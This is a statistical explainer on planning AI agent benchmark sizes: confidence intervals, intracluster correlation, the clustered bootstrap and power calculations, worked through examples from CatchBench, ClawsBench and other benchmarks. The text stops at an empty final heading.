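# How many task clusters an agent benchmark needs before a confidence interval excludes a pass threshold

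## Scores, intervals, bars and task clusters

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing an AI agent, which is a language model that uses software tools over many steps to change a flight booking, repair a program or fill in a spreadsheet. The agent attempts each task, often several times, and a checker marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. The score is usually the share of attempts that pass. Developers and researchers may compare it with a threshold they chose beforehand, such as the minimum for releasing a product. This comparison is unreliable on a small benchmark, because a different set of similar tasks would have produced a somewhat different score, and the margin of error may be wide enough to include the threshold. More tasks would narrow the margin. The number needed has to be counted in task clusters, which are independent groups of results, because five attempts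 at one task usually carry less information than one attempt at each of five tasks.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 480 tasks that investment bankers, management consultants and lawyers wrote from their own kind of work. Each agent tried every task eight times. To score an agent, the researchers calculated the share of its attempts that passed on each task, then averaged those shares over the 480 tasks. The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 24.0 percent, which is the chance that a single attempt passes on a task picked at random from the benchmark.

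In this report, a bar is a fixed score, stated in advance, against which someone judges the result of the whole benchmark. Passing a single attempt may also depend on a cutoff, which this report does not call a bar. For example, *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes checking an agent's answer against a list of factual claims and passing it if the average credit per claim is at least 0.75.

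### The score as an estimate

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, so the benchmark score is an estimate of the score on that population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions included, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions.

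For someone who cares only about these 480 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no error, and the only uncertainty comes from chance in individual attempts. Most people who set a bar care about the wider population of tasks. A company that wants an agent for its customer service, for example, will never see the benchmark's own customers. The number of clusters matters only when the score is meant to estimate performance on that wider population.

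The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over repeated samples of tasks. For n independent tasks with one pass-or-fail attempt each and a pass rate of s, Miller estimates it as √(s(1 − s)/n). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. An agent that passes 70 of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points and an interval of about 61 to 79 percent. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks, so with 400 tasks and the same pass rate, the interval would be about 65.5 to 74.5 percent.

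The 95 percent means that if researchers repeatedly drew fresh sets of 100 tasks and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true score. Saying that the true score has a 95 percent probability of lying between 61 and 79 requires a further assumption about which true scores were plausible before the test, and the formula contains no such assumption. The interval is also not a forecast of the next benchmark score, which has sampling error of its own.

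An interval also covers only the source of error included in its calculation. Bandi and colleagues had three language models judge every task in their benchmark, and an agent's score changed by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge. Resampling tasks under one judge would not reveal that variation.

### Bars, and what it takes to exclude one

A bar may be a developer's release criterion, the score a product must reach before it ships. A safety policy may set a capability threshold, the score at which a model counts as able to do something dangerous and stricter safeguards apply. In that case, a high score is the worrying result. The builders of a monitoring system may also set a warning level, the score below which they would not trust its alarms.

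Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, report 95 percent intervals alongside a bar of this last kind. They score detectors, which are programs that read the record of an agent's run and estimate whether it has failed or will fail. The score is ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random failed run above a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They compare the detectors with a warning bar of 0.70 after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of each run.

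One of their detectors, "full", uses every feature they extract from a run: its size, counts of events, and how later steps depend on earlier ones. Its results show all three positions an interval can take.

- **Wholly above the bar.** On SWE-Gym, a collection of programming runs, the detector scored 0.808 from the first quarter of each run, with an interval of 0.762 to 0.854. Even the bottom of the interval clears 0.70.
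- **Wholly below the bar.** On tau-bench, a collection of customer-service runs for an airline and a shop, it scored 0.635 from the first quarter, with an interval of 0.574 to 0.693. Even the top falls short.
- **Straddling the bar.** On complete tau-bench runs it scored 0.665, with an interval of 0.607 to 0.719. The bar lies inside.

An interval excludes the bar when it lies wholly above or wholly below it. An interval that contains the bar shows neither a pass nor a failure. The detector's score of 0.665 is under 0.70, but the data are compatible with a true value of 0.71 as well as with one of 0.62. A score above the bar can also be inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues report a "time to detection", the earliest point in a run at which the score itself reaches 0.70, whatever its interval. By that rule, another of their detectors, "auditable", reaches the bar on SWE-Gym after a quarter of the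 run, but its interval there is 0.687 to 0.789, which still contains the bar.

An interval can exclude one bar and include another. In a separate comparison on the first quarter of SWE-Gym runs, Zhao and colleagues measured how much dependency features raise a detector's ROC-AUC when it already has a flexible model of run size. The gain was 0.005, with an interval of −0.010 to 0.020. The interval includes zero, so the comparison doesn't show whether the features help or hurt. But the whole interval lies below 0.03, which the researchers had set before the calculation as the smallest worthwhile gain. They describe that figure as an editorial judgment that has not been validated as an operational threshold.

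It also matters that the bar is stated in advance, because anyone who chooses a bar after seeing an interval can find one that the interval excludes. Zhao and colleagues fixed their comparisons with 0.70 before scoring on tau-bench, but they assembled the matching set for SWE-Gym after seeing the scores, and they label those readings exploratory. The clear result at 0.808 is therefore weaker evidence than its distance from the bar suggests. Each collection also has twenty such readings, and the intervals are not adjusted for one another. Even if every interval had exactly 95 percent coverage, one in twenty would miss its true value on average.

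### Why four attempts are not four observations

The 660 tau-bench runs in CatchBench come from 165 tasks, each attempted by four different agent models. Putting n = 660 into a formula for independent results would be wrong, because some tasks are hard for nearly every agent. If three agents have failed to resolve a customer's refund, the fourth is more likely to fail too, so its failure adds little information. The four results share the task as a source of variation and therefore form one task cluster.

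Miller's model treats each result as the sum of the task's average pass rate and the luck of the particular attempt. More attempts at the same tasks average out the luck but don't reduce the variance that comes from which tasks the benchmark happened to include. If average pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the variance from luck averages 1/6. Going from one attempt per task to four then halves the variance of the score, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Four times as many fresh tasks, with one attempt each, would cut it by three quarters.

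The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike results within one cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In Miller's example, it is the variance between tasks divided by the total variance, 1/12 ÷ 1/4, or one third.

The cost in precision follows in a few lines. Let each result have variance σ², let any two results on the same task have correlation ρ, and let there be m attempts per task. The sum of the m results has variance mσ² from the results themselves and m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the task's average:

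(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the results were independent, the variance of the score would be σ²/m. Clustering multiplies this variance by the factor in square brackets, which is called the design effect. With ρ = 1/3 and four attempts, the design effect is 2, so the variance is 2 × σ²/4 = σ²/2. This is half the variance from a single attempt, as in Miller's calculation.

For a measured value, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, a benchmark of office work in simulated email, calendar and document services, report an intracluster correlation of 0.48 from a pilot. With four attempts per task the design effect is

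1 + (4 − 1) × 0.48 = 2.44

The standard error grows by the square root of that, about 1.56. If the same correlation held for pass rates on tau-bench, 660 runs would give about as much information as 270 independent runs. This is only an illustration, because the pilot repeated one agent on each task, while the four attempts at each tau-bench task come from four different models and may agree more or less closely than the pilot's runs did.

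With the same ρ, after a handful of attempts per task, only new tasks reduce the variance much further. Four attempts per task bring the variance down to 0.61 times its value with one attempt, eight to about 0.55 times, and an unlimited number to 0.48 times.

Ignoring the clusters can make an interval exclude a bar that it should contain. Claude Opus 4.6, with the benchmark's full set of instructions, passed 63 percent of about 100 attempts on ClawsBench, five on each of the 20 tasks that measure success and not safety. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of roughly 54 to 72 percent, which would exclude a hypothetical bar at 50. Li and colleagues use the task as the unit and report an interval of 42 to 82 percent, which easily includes 50. The ratio of the two widths implies a design effect above 4 and an intracluster correlation (ρ) between roughly 0.8 and 0.9, far above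 the pilot's 0.48. The two values need not agree, because the pilot used a weaker model and included safety tasks in its mix. The mismatch is still a good reason to be wary of applying a ρ from one setting to another.

Clusters can come from related questions as well as from attempts. MGSM, a mathematics test, poses 250 problems in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Miller reports that, on results from Anthropic's models, the standard error that accounts for these clusters was 1.88 times the naive one. It was about three times the naive one on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage of text, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The increase depends heavily on the test, so evaluators have to measure it for each one.

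### The clustered bootstrap

For a plain average such as a pass rate, Miller gives a formula for the clustered standard error and sees no need for anything more elaborate. ROC-AUC is harder to handle because it compares pairs of runs, one failed and one successful, and many pairs join runs from two different tasks. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a clustered bootstrap for tau-bench, which resamples whole tasks from the existing benchmark to simulate drawing a new one.

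1. Draw 165 tasks at random from the 165 in the data, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some tasks come up more than once and others not at all. Take 50 from the airline tasks and 115 from the retail tasks, the same mix as in the original.
2. Bring along all four attempts at every task drawn. A task that came up twice brings eight.
3. Recompute the ROC-AUC on the resulting 660 runs.
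4. Repeat the first three steps until there are 10,000 recomputed scores.
5. Put the scores in order and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the ends of the 95 percent interval.

The standard deviation of the 10,000 scores, called the clustered bootstrap SD, estimates the standard error. Zhao and colleagues keep the detectors' predictions fixed rather than retraining a detector on each redrawn set, and they warn that their intervals leave out the variation that retraining would add.

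Li and colleagues do much the same with pass rates. They average the attempts within each task, then resample the 20 or 24 task averages. Clusters can also be units other than tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) resamples whole software repositories for part of its analysis of early failure prediction in coding agents. When every run belongs to a different task, as with the 376 runs that CatchBench takes from SWE-Gym, resampling tasks is equivalent to resampling runs.

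For the "full" detector on complete tau-bench runs, the observed score is 0.035 below the bar of 0.70, and the clustered bootstrap SD is 0.028. The interval extends 1.96 times 0.028, or about 0.055, on either side of the score, so its upper end is roughly 0.02 above the bar. Additional task clusters would have to narrow the interval enough to remove that overlap.

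## Projecting the count from the observed score

The simplest way to find how many clusters would remove the overlap is to assume that the detector's score stays at 0.665 while the standard error shrinks as new tasks are added. The projected count is the number of clusters at which the top of the interval falls to 0.70.

The calculation needs three quantities, and a published score with an interval usually supplies them all. N₀ is the number of task clusters in the existing sample, SE₀ is the standard error of the score on that sample, and the gap is the observed score minus the bar. If the standard error falls with the square root of the number of clusters, a sample of N clusters will have a standard error of

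SE₀ × √(N₀/N)

One end of the interval touches the bar when

1.96 × SE₀ × √(N₀/N) = |gap|

Squaring both sides and solving for N gives the projected count:

N = N₀ × (1.96 × SE₀ / |gap|)²

With more clusters than this, the interval excludes the pass threshold. The vertical lines denote the absolute value of the gap, so a score 3 points above the threshold has the same projected count as a score 3 points below it, provided their standard errors are equal.

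Since 1.96 × SE₀ is half the width of the interval, the formula also works on a published interval alone. Claude Opus 4.6's interval on the 20 ClawsBench success tasks has a half-width of 20 points, and its score of 63 percent is 13 points above the hypothetical bar of 50. The projected count is 20 × (20/13)², or about 48 tasks.

The square root is an assumption, and the standard error may fall a little faster or slower than that. If it is proportional to N^(−b) for some other rate b, the same steps lead to

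N = N₀ × (1.96 × SE₀ / |gap|)^(1/b)

With b = ½ the exponent is 2, as before. If the interval narrows more slowly as the sample grows, b is smaller and the exponent is larger. An interval that is 1.57 times too wide requires a sample about 2.5 times as large when b is 0.5, and about 2.7 times as large when b is 0.45. A closed-form count assumes b = ½, while a count with measured scaling uses a rate researchers fitted to subsamples of their own data.

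The observed score is a good basis for planning because it is the best single estimate of the true score that the existing data provide. An evaluator who plans with another value has to justify it. SE₀ already includes the effect of clustering, so nobody has to guess an intracluster correlation or model how hard the tasks are, which matters most for a measure such as ROC-AUC. Anyone with the published score and interval can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer, apart from rounding. However, the result only expresses, in tasks, how wide the present interval is compared with the gap, and is not a forecast.

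### A pass rate against a bar of 70 percent

For a pass rate, an evaluator can work out the count before there is any measured standard error, by assuming a value for the intracluster correlation. Suppose that the bar is 70 percent, that an agent attempts each task four times, and that the correlation is 0.48, as in the ClawsBench pilot. The design effect is then 2.44. With N tasks and an observed pass rate of s, the squared standard error is

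2.44 × s(1 − s)/(4N) = 0.61 × s(1 − s)/N

Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the gap gives

N = 1.96² × 0.61 × s(1 − s) / gap²

For an observed score of 75 percent, s(1 − s) is 0.1875 and the gap is 0.05, so N is just under 176. The table gives the number of tasks, rounded up to a whole number, for several observed scores.

| Observed pass rate | Gap, in points | Task clusters | Attempts at four per task |
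|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −10 | 57 | 228 |
| 65% | −5 | 214 | 856 |
| 68% | −2 | 1,275 | 5,100 |
| 71% | +1 | 4,826 | 19,304 |
| 72% | +2 | 1,182 | 4,728 |
| 75% | +5 | 176 | 704 |
| 80% | +10 | 38 | 152 |

The formula divides by the square of the gap between the observed score and the threshold, so halving the gap multiplies the count by four. With a 70 percent threshold, an observed score of 72 percent instead of 80 shrinks the gap from 10 points to 2, which alone would multiply the count by 25. The actual factor is about 31 because pass rates also vary more the closer they are to 50 percent. For the same reason, a score below the threshold needs somewhat more tasks than one equally far above it.

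At an observed score of 72 percent, the benchmark would need 1,937 tasks with one attempt per task, or 1,182 with four. But making four attempts per task raises the total number of attempts from 1,937 to 4,728, and no number of attempts could bring the count of tasks below about 930. Four attempts per task therefore save money only if writing a task costs much more than running an agent on it.

The row for 71 percent shows that an evaluator would need nearly 5,000 tasks to establish that the agent is above 70 percent, possibly by a margin too small to affect anyone who uses it. The evaluator may do better to ask whether a point either way matters than to commission the tasks. If a contract or safety policy sets the threshold, the evaluator may not have that choice.

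### The twenty scores in CatchBench

CatchBench tests detectors, and its bar of 0.70 applies to their ROC-AUC. The agents are the four models that handled customers' requests on tau-bench. They had finished all 660 runs before Zhao and colleagues scored anything, and the outcomes of those runs, 363 failures and 297 successes, serve only as labels. CatchBench sets no bar for the agents' pass rate of 45 percent.

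Pairing every failed run with every successful one gives 107,811 pairs, but they all come from the same 165 tasks, so the pair count overstates the sample size.

Zhao and colleagues test five detectors on these runs. "Size" uses run length and event counts. "Auditable" adds the density and shape of the dependencies between steps, adjusted for run size. "Full" adds further features of the dependencies and of how the run unfolded. The researchers train these three on runs with known outcomes, using five-fold cross-validation. They divide the runs into five parts, train a detector on four and score the fifth, and rotate until every run has a prediction from a detector that did not train on it. They repeat this for five random divisions and average the predictions.

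The fourth detector, ECOD, is an off-the-shelf method that detects unusual runs without using outcomes. The fifth, "dep-span", uses a single number that measures how far back the dependencies reach in the run so far.

All twenty scores, from five detectors at four points in the run, are below 0.70. The table lists the gap first, then the number of task clusters projected with measured scaling. The current sample has 165 clusters.

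| Detector | 25% of run | 50% | 75% | Complete run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.074; 103 | −0.083; 92 | −0.083; 95 | −0.084; 91 |
| Auditable | −0.075; 103 | −0.083; 91 | −0.061; 151 | −0.038; 434 |
| Full | −0.065; 137 | −0.072; 106 | −0.057; 163 | −0.035; 410 |
| ECOD | −0.154; 19 | −0.147; 27 | −0.138; 31 | −0.145; 27 |
| Dep-span | −0.197; 1 | −0.170; 4 | −0.135; 24 | −0.132; 42 |

For eighteen of the twenty scores, the count is at most 165 and the interval already lies entirely below the 0.70 threshold. The smallest margin among these is for "full" after three quarters of the run, where the count is 163 and the interval's upper end is 0.003 below the threshold. The intervals for the other two scores, "auditable" and "full" on complete runs, contain 0.70.

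Apart from "dep-span", every detector has a standard error between 0.028 and 0.032 at all four points, so nearly all the variation in its counts comes from the gap. "Full" closely follows the inverse-square rule. Between the halfway point and the end of the run, its gap roughly halves, from 0.072 to 0.035, and its count nearly quadruples, from 106 to 410.

The smallest counts have no practical meaning. The count for "dep-span" after a quarter of the run is 1, for example, but nobody can estimate the variation between tasks from a single task. Its standard error there is only 0.002, probably because the number it uses is the same for most runs that early, so most pairs are tied and its score stays near 0.5. Zhao and colleagues mark every count below 40 as an extrapolation because they checked how the standard error falls only between 40 and 165 clusters. The counts of 410 and 434 are above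 that range.

### Recomputing the two large counts

For "full" on complete runs, the published gap is −0.035 and the standard error is 0.028. The closed form gives

165 × (1.96 × 0.028 / 0.035)² ≈ 406

Zhao and colleagues report 408 for the closed form and 410 with measured scaling. For "auditable", with a gap of −0.038 and a standard error of 0.030, the same calculation gives about 395, but the published figures are 412 and 434. The recomputed counts also reverse the published order of the two detectors.

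Rounding accounts for these differences. A printed gap of 0.035 and standard error of 0.028 are consistent with counts from about 380 to about 430, depending on the unrounded values. Elsewhere, the paper gives the two scores to four decimal places, as 0.6647 and 0.6624, so the gaps are closer to 0.0353 and 0.0376. With those gaps, standard errors of roughly 0.0283 and 0.0303, which round to the printed values, reproduce the closed-form counts of 408 and 412.

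The counts with measured scaling follow from the fitted rates, which are 0.497 for "full" and 0.474 for "auditable". The "full" rate is so close to ½ that it adds only two clusters, while the "auditable" rate adds about twenty. For scores whose intervals already exclude the pass threshold, a rate below ½ lowers the count instead, because the standard error also grows more slowly as tasks are removed. For example, ECOD's count after a quarter of the run is 23 in closed form and 19 with measured scaling.

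A small choice in how to compute the score affects the projected count about as much as the rate does. CatchBench's leaderboard averages the ROC-AUC values from the separate parts of the cross-validation, which gives 0.665 for "auditable" on complete runs. The comparison with the bar uses a single ROC-AUC calculated from the averaged predictions, which is 0.662. Using the leaderboard's score in the formula, with the standard error unchanged, would raise the closed-form count from 412 to about 475.

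The formula also assumes a symmetric interval, but the bootstrap interval is slightly asymmetric. For "full" it reaches 0.058 below the score and 0.054 above it. Only the upper side matters for a score under the bar, and projecting from it gives about 390 clusters. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the bootstrap itself adds random error of about 0.002 to the ends of these intervals, which is enough to move the result by some 30 clusters in either direction. The projected 410 is therefore better read as roughly 400, and a difference of two clusters between methods is too small to matter.

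### More clusters would not help a detector pass

The published counts appear under the heading "Clusters needed", which readers may mistake for the number of clusters needed to pass. The paper's conclusion makes this mistake more likely because it lists 410 and 434 among possible extensions, just after the statement that no detector's score reaches 0.70 on tau-bench.

If "full" still scored 0.665 on 410 clusters, its interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.70. A few more clusters would put the whole interval below the bar, which would show that the detector falls short. If the score remained unchanged, a still larger sample would narrow the interval around 0.665 but could never lift it above 0.70.

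To pass at 410 clusters, the detector would need a score of about 0.735 on the whole sample, which would put the bottom of the interval at 0.70. It scored 0.665 on the first 165 clusters, so it would need about 0.78 on the 245 new ones. This figure is rough because ROC-AUC is not a simple average over tasks, but it is well above any score the five detectors have achieved on tau-bench.

The size of a count doesn't indicate a detector's quality either. The two detectors with the largest counts are the two best on complete runs. They need more tasks because their scores are closer to the 0.70 threshold, and separating 0.665 from 0.70 takes a narrower interval than separating 0.555 from 0.70. ECOD, at 0.555, is far enough below the threshold that 27 clusters would be enough. If "full" improved to 0.69, its projected count would rise into the thousands. As its score rose beyond 0.70, the count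 would fall again, and the projected verdict would be a pass.

SWE-Gym provides a case above the 0.70 threshold. "Auditable" scores 0.738 there after a quarter of the run, a gap of +0.038, the same size as its gap on complete tau-bench runs. The interval from 376 runs extends 0.051 on either side of the score. With one run per task, the projected count is 376 × (0.051/0.038)², or about 680 tasks. If the score stayed the same, the interval from 680 tasks would lie wholly above 0.70. The formula treats the two cases identically, so only the sign of the gap shows whether the interval from the larger sample would lie above or below the threshold.

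An interval below the threshold would disappoint the developer of a failure detector, who would have paid for 245 more tau-bench tasks only to learn that the product isn't good enough. But a laboratory that has to show that a model remains under a dangerous-capability threshold wants that result, and an equivalent set of extra tasks could supply the evidence it lacks.

A count also applies to only one threshold. The "full" detector would need only about 70 clusters to exclude a threshold of 0.75, fewer than half of those it already has. It would need about 2,350 to exclude 0.65, and it would then pass.

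### The counts as design targets

Zhao and colleagues call the counts design targets for a future study on the benchmark and state that a larger sample could move the score in either direction. Their calculation projects only the standard error and keeps every score, label and threshold fixed. They call the exercise exploratory because they proposed it after reading the twenty verdicts.

That last admission matters less here than it would for a claim that a detector works. The bar of 0.70 was set before the scores existed, and the closed form leaves nothing to adjust once the score, the standard error and the bar are known. The researchers could choose which four of the twenty scores to use for fitting the rate of fall, but they named the four, which include the two unresolved scores, before drawing any subsamples. For each of the other sixteen scores, they calculated the count using whichever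 of the four fitted rates requires the most clusters.

Holding the score fixed is a stronger assumption for CatchBench than for an ordinary pass rate, because three of the five detectors are trained on the same collection of runs used to test them. The projection applies to the "full" detector as it now stands. If a future study trained it on 1,640 runs instead of 660, it might well improve, and its score could rise for a reason unrelated to sampling error.

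The score could also be lower on new tasks, because the cross-validation splits the tau-bench runs individually and does not keep the four attempts at a task together. A detector may therefore have trained on three attempts at a task before it rates the fourth, an advantage it would lose on unseen tasks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not measure performance on such tasks. Running the existing detectors on 245 new tasks would be a harder test than the one that produced the score of 0.665.

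Despite those reservations, the target is useful for budgeting. CatchBench already uses every task in its tau-bench collection, so reaching 410 clusters would take 245 more. To match the present design, about 74 would be airline tasks and 171 shop tasks, and the same four agent models would attempt each one, for 980 new runs. "Auditable" would require 269 more tasks and 1,076 new runs.

A study of this size is large but feasible. If the projection had been 40,000 clusters, it would have been sensible to leave the question open or look for a better detector. Rounding, the choice of scaling and the asymmetric interval together shift the projection by only tens of clusters, so it is accurate enough to show whether a study is feasible.

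It may be hard to find 245 more tasks of the same kind. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers now mark the original tau-bench as outdated, and its successors have corrected task sets and new domains such as telecoms and banking. Tasks from these later versions would enlarge the sample but also change the population that the score describes, so a projection from the old tasks might not apply to the mixture. CatchBench may also change, because Zhao and colleagues describe the paper as a work in progress in the documentation for their released code. In the results reported there, as in the paper, no method reaches 0.70 at any point in the tau-bench runs.

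An evaluator with a fixed budget can instead use the formula to find the smallest gap between the observed score and the threshold that the budget would allow them to detect. Under the assumptions of the pass-rate table, with a threshold of 70 percent and four attempts per task, a confidence interval from 165 tasks would exclude the threshold if the observed score were just over 5 points above it. With 480 tasks, the number in APEX-Agents, the gap would be about 3 points. If the evaluator expects the agent to score within a point or two of the threshold, the interval from either benchmark is likely to include it.

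The projected count should be the minimum for such a budget. Even if the true value for "full" were 0.665, a new study with 410 clusters would have only about an even chance of excluding 0.70, because its observed score would be as likely to fall above 0.665 as below it.

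## Choosing the count for a stated chance of success

The chance is even because the projection puts the top of the interval right at the bar. With 408 clusters, the closed-form count for "full" on complete runs, the standard error would be about 0.018, so an observed score of 0.665 would put the top of the interval at the bar of 0.70. A new sample is unlikely to score exactly 0.665. At 0.660 the interval would be entirely below the bar, and at 0.670 it would contain the bar.

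An evaluator who wants better odds of excluding the threshold can set them before the study. The evaluator chooses the smallest gap between the true score and the threshold that would matter in practice, and the study's power, which is the probability of excluding the threshold if the gap is that large. These two choices and an estimate of the standard error determine the number of task clusters needed.

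Let Δ be the distance between the true score and the bar, and let SE be the standard error at the planned sample size. Over repeated samples, the observed gap roughly follows a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation SE. The interval excludes the bar on the correct side when the observed gap is more than 1.96 × SE, which happens with probability

power = Φ(Δ/SE − 1.96)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The projected count is the sample size at which the gap equals 1.96 × SE. If the observed gap equals the true gap, the term in brackets is zero at that count, so the chance of success is Φ(0), or 50 percent. The interval could also fall entirely on the wrong side of the threshold, but the chance of that is below one in 20,000.

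### Counts for 80 and 90 percent power

Since 80 percent of a standard normal distribution lies below 0.842, a study has 80 percent power when Δ is 1.96 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors. For 90 percent power, the figure is 1.96 + 1.282 = 3.242. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of clusters, so the projected count has to grow by these factors:

- for 80 percent power, (2.802/1.96)² ≈ 2.04
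- for 90 percent power, (3.242/1.96)² ≈ 2.74

These factors are the same for every benchmark, metric and gap, as long as the normal approximation and the square-root rule hold. The required count for "full" rises from 408 clusters to about 834 for 80 percent power and 1,116 for 90 percent. Tau-bench has 165 tasks, so it would need about 669 or 951 new ones instead of 243. In the pass-rate example, with a threshold of 70 percent and a true rate of 75 percent, the count rises from 176 tasks to about 360 for 80 percent power and 481 for 90 percent.

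The choice between the closed form and the fitted rate matters more at these sizes. For "auditable", 80 percent power takes about 842 clusters using the closed form and about 920 using its fitted rate. That gap is about 78 clusters, compared with 22 between the two projected counts. Both 842 and 920 are at least five times the largest sample on which Zhao and colleagues could check the rate.

An evaluator might add new task clusters to the existing 165 instead of drawing a new sample. If the true score is 0.665, a total of 408 clusters still gives a 50 percent chance of excluding the threshold, because the new tasks are as likely to pull the combined score up as down. At larger sizes the old tasks raise the chance slightly, and about 780 clusters in total would give an 80 percent chance. But the evaluator would then have tested the score twice, at 165 clusters and again at the end. If the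 true score were exactly at the threshold, the chance of wrongly excluding it at least once would rise from 5 percent to between 8 and 9 percent.

### Planning formulas for evaluations

This order of work is standard outside AI. In *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, Lenth (2001) plans a blood-pressure trial by first stating the reduction the trial should be able to detect, 15 mm Hg. He then sets the power at 80 percent and the significance level at 0.05, and takes a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg from past experience with similar subjects. The 15 mm Hg comes from the goals of the experiment and doesn't depend on any earlier trial's result.

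Miller supplied a formula of this kind for language-model evaluations. It gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two models that answer the same questions:

n = (1.96 + z)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

The z is 0.842 for 80 percent power. ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' average scores. σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances due to randomness in each model's answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. His example assumes no randomness in the answers, an ω² of 1/9 and a δ of 3 percentage points, so 80 percent power takes about 969 questions. He concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. He says the inputs are fictional, so the 1,000 is a rule of thumb for comparing two models under those assumptions.

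A comparison with a bar needs fewer terms, because the bar is a fixed number with no sampling error. Removing model B leaves

n = (1.96 + z)² × (Var(x) + σ²/K) / δ²

where Var(x) is the variance of the average pass rate between tasks. If those rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent makes four attempts at each task, the variance is 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80 percent power then takes about 392 tasks. When the questions themselves come in related groups, Miller replaces each variance with a clustered version estimated from earlier results, and he advises anyone who estimates it from a subsample to draw whole clusters.

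The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that an evaluation with a fixed number of questions would detect with the stated power. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers this from about 13 points to 7.5. For the agent with a 70 percent bar and four attempts per task, 165 tasks would give 80 percent power only if the true pass rate were at least about 7 points above the bar. The interval would exclude the bar if the observed pass rate were just over 5 points above it, but an agent whose true pass rate is that far above the bar would score that high only about half the time.

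According to Chandrahas (2026), Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that many standard test sets in language processing were too small to reliably detect the improvements that papers claimed. Chandrahas's software library, *evalci*, has a power function that returns the number of items needed to detect a given gap at 80 percent power, either from a formula for two proportions or by simulation.

The function's closed-form formula is poorly suited to comparing one agent with a fixed pass threshold. It allows for sampling error in two models, so it gives about 1,250 items for distinguishing 75 percent from 70, while one agent attempting each task once needs about 590 to exclude a fixed threshold. The formula also assumes that items are independent, so an evaluator who entered repeated attempts as items would end up with too few tasks. The library handles clusters in a separate function for intervals.

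### A test of the formula under clustering

*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) derives a power formula for comparing a score with a fixed threshold when the data are clustered, and checks it by simulation. The metric is F1, which combines the share of positive cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct, and the threshold is 0.80. The simulated classifier correctly identifies 82 percent of positive cases and 85 percent of negative ones, giving a true F1 of about 0.82. Each cluster holds 100 observations, and the rate of positive cases varies between clusters.

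For 90 percent power, the formula gave 98 clusters. The researchers simulated that study 1,000 times, and it showed F1 to be above the pass threshold in 90.3 percent of the simulations. The share was 82.8 percent with 79 clusters and 92.7 percent with 118. A separate plan for 80 percent power required 71 clusters and succeeded 80.2 percent of the time. With 1,000 repetitions, chance alone could move these percentages by about two points, so the agreement with the planned power is about as close as such a test can show.

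However, Hong and colleagues took the variance for the formula from a simulated pilot of 2,000 clusters, about twenty times larger than the study they were planning. They did this to get stable reference values and say that it is not meant as a practical requirement. The simulation therefore confirms the arithmetic when the variance and the true score are almost exactly known, but an evaluator with a small pilot would not know either that precisely.

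Their example with real data is closer to that position. The task was to recognise activities such as walking or sitting from smartphone sensors, and each of the 30 people was a cluster. Two people supplied the training data, three the pilot data, and the other 25 the final test data. The pilot score was 0.786 against a bar of 0.755, and the formula gave 23 as the number of people needed for 90 percent power. The final test on 25 people gave a score of 0.774 with a 95 percent interval of 0.734 to 0.814, which contains the bar.

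A single miss proves little, since a study with 90 percent power fails one time in ten. The standard error is more informative, because it was 0.020 in the test, about twice the 0.010 that the pilot's variance implies for 25 people. If the true gap was still the pilot's 0.031, a standard error of 0.020 gave the study about 46 percent power, and reaching 90 percent would have taken roughly 90 people. The pilot's three clusters were far too few to estimate the variance between clusters.

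### One-sided criteria

Hong and colleagues count a success when a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound clears the pass threshold. This bound lies 1.645 standard errors from the score, rather than the 1.96 used for a two-sided interval. Someone who only wants to know whether a product is good enough to release, or whether a model is safely under a capability threshold, may prefer this criterion because only one direction matters. It also needs fewer clusters, as the counts for "full" show.

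| Chance of excluding the bar | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 408 | 287 |
| 80% | 834 | 657 |
| 90% | 1,116 | 910 |

A one-sided 95 percent bound needs fewer clusters than a two-sided 95 percent interval: 30 percent fewer at the projected count, 21 percent fewer at 80 percent power and 18 percent fewer at 90 percent power. The reduction comes entirely from accepting more errors. If the true score is exactly at the threshold, the two-sided interval lies wholly on the favoured side 2.5 percent of the time, and the one-sided bound excludes the threshold 5 percent of the time. An evaluator who keeps the error rate at 2.5 percent needs a critical value of 1.96 and the larger counts.

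The direction of the test also has to be chosen before the score is known, because choosing it afterward doubles the error rate to 10 percent. The figure of 287 clusters applies only if the plan was to show that "full" falls short of 0.70. A developer who had planned to show that it passes would use the lower bound instead.

### Power computed after the result

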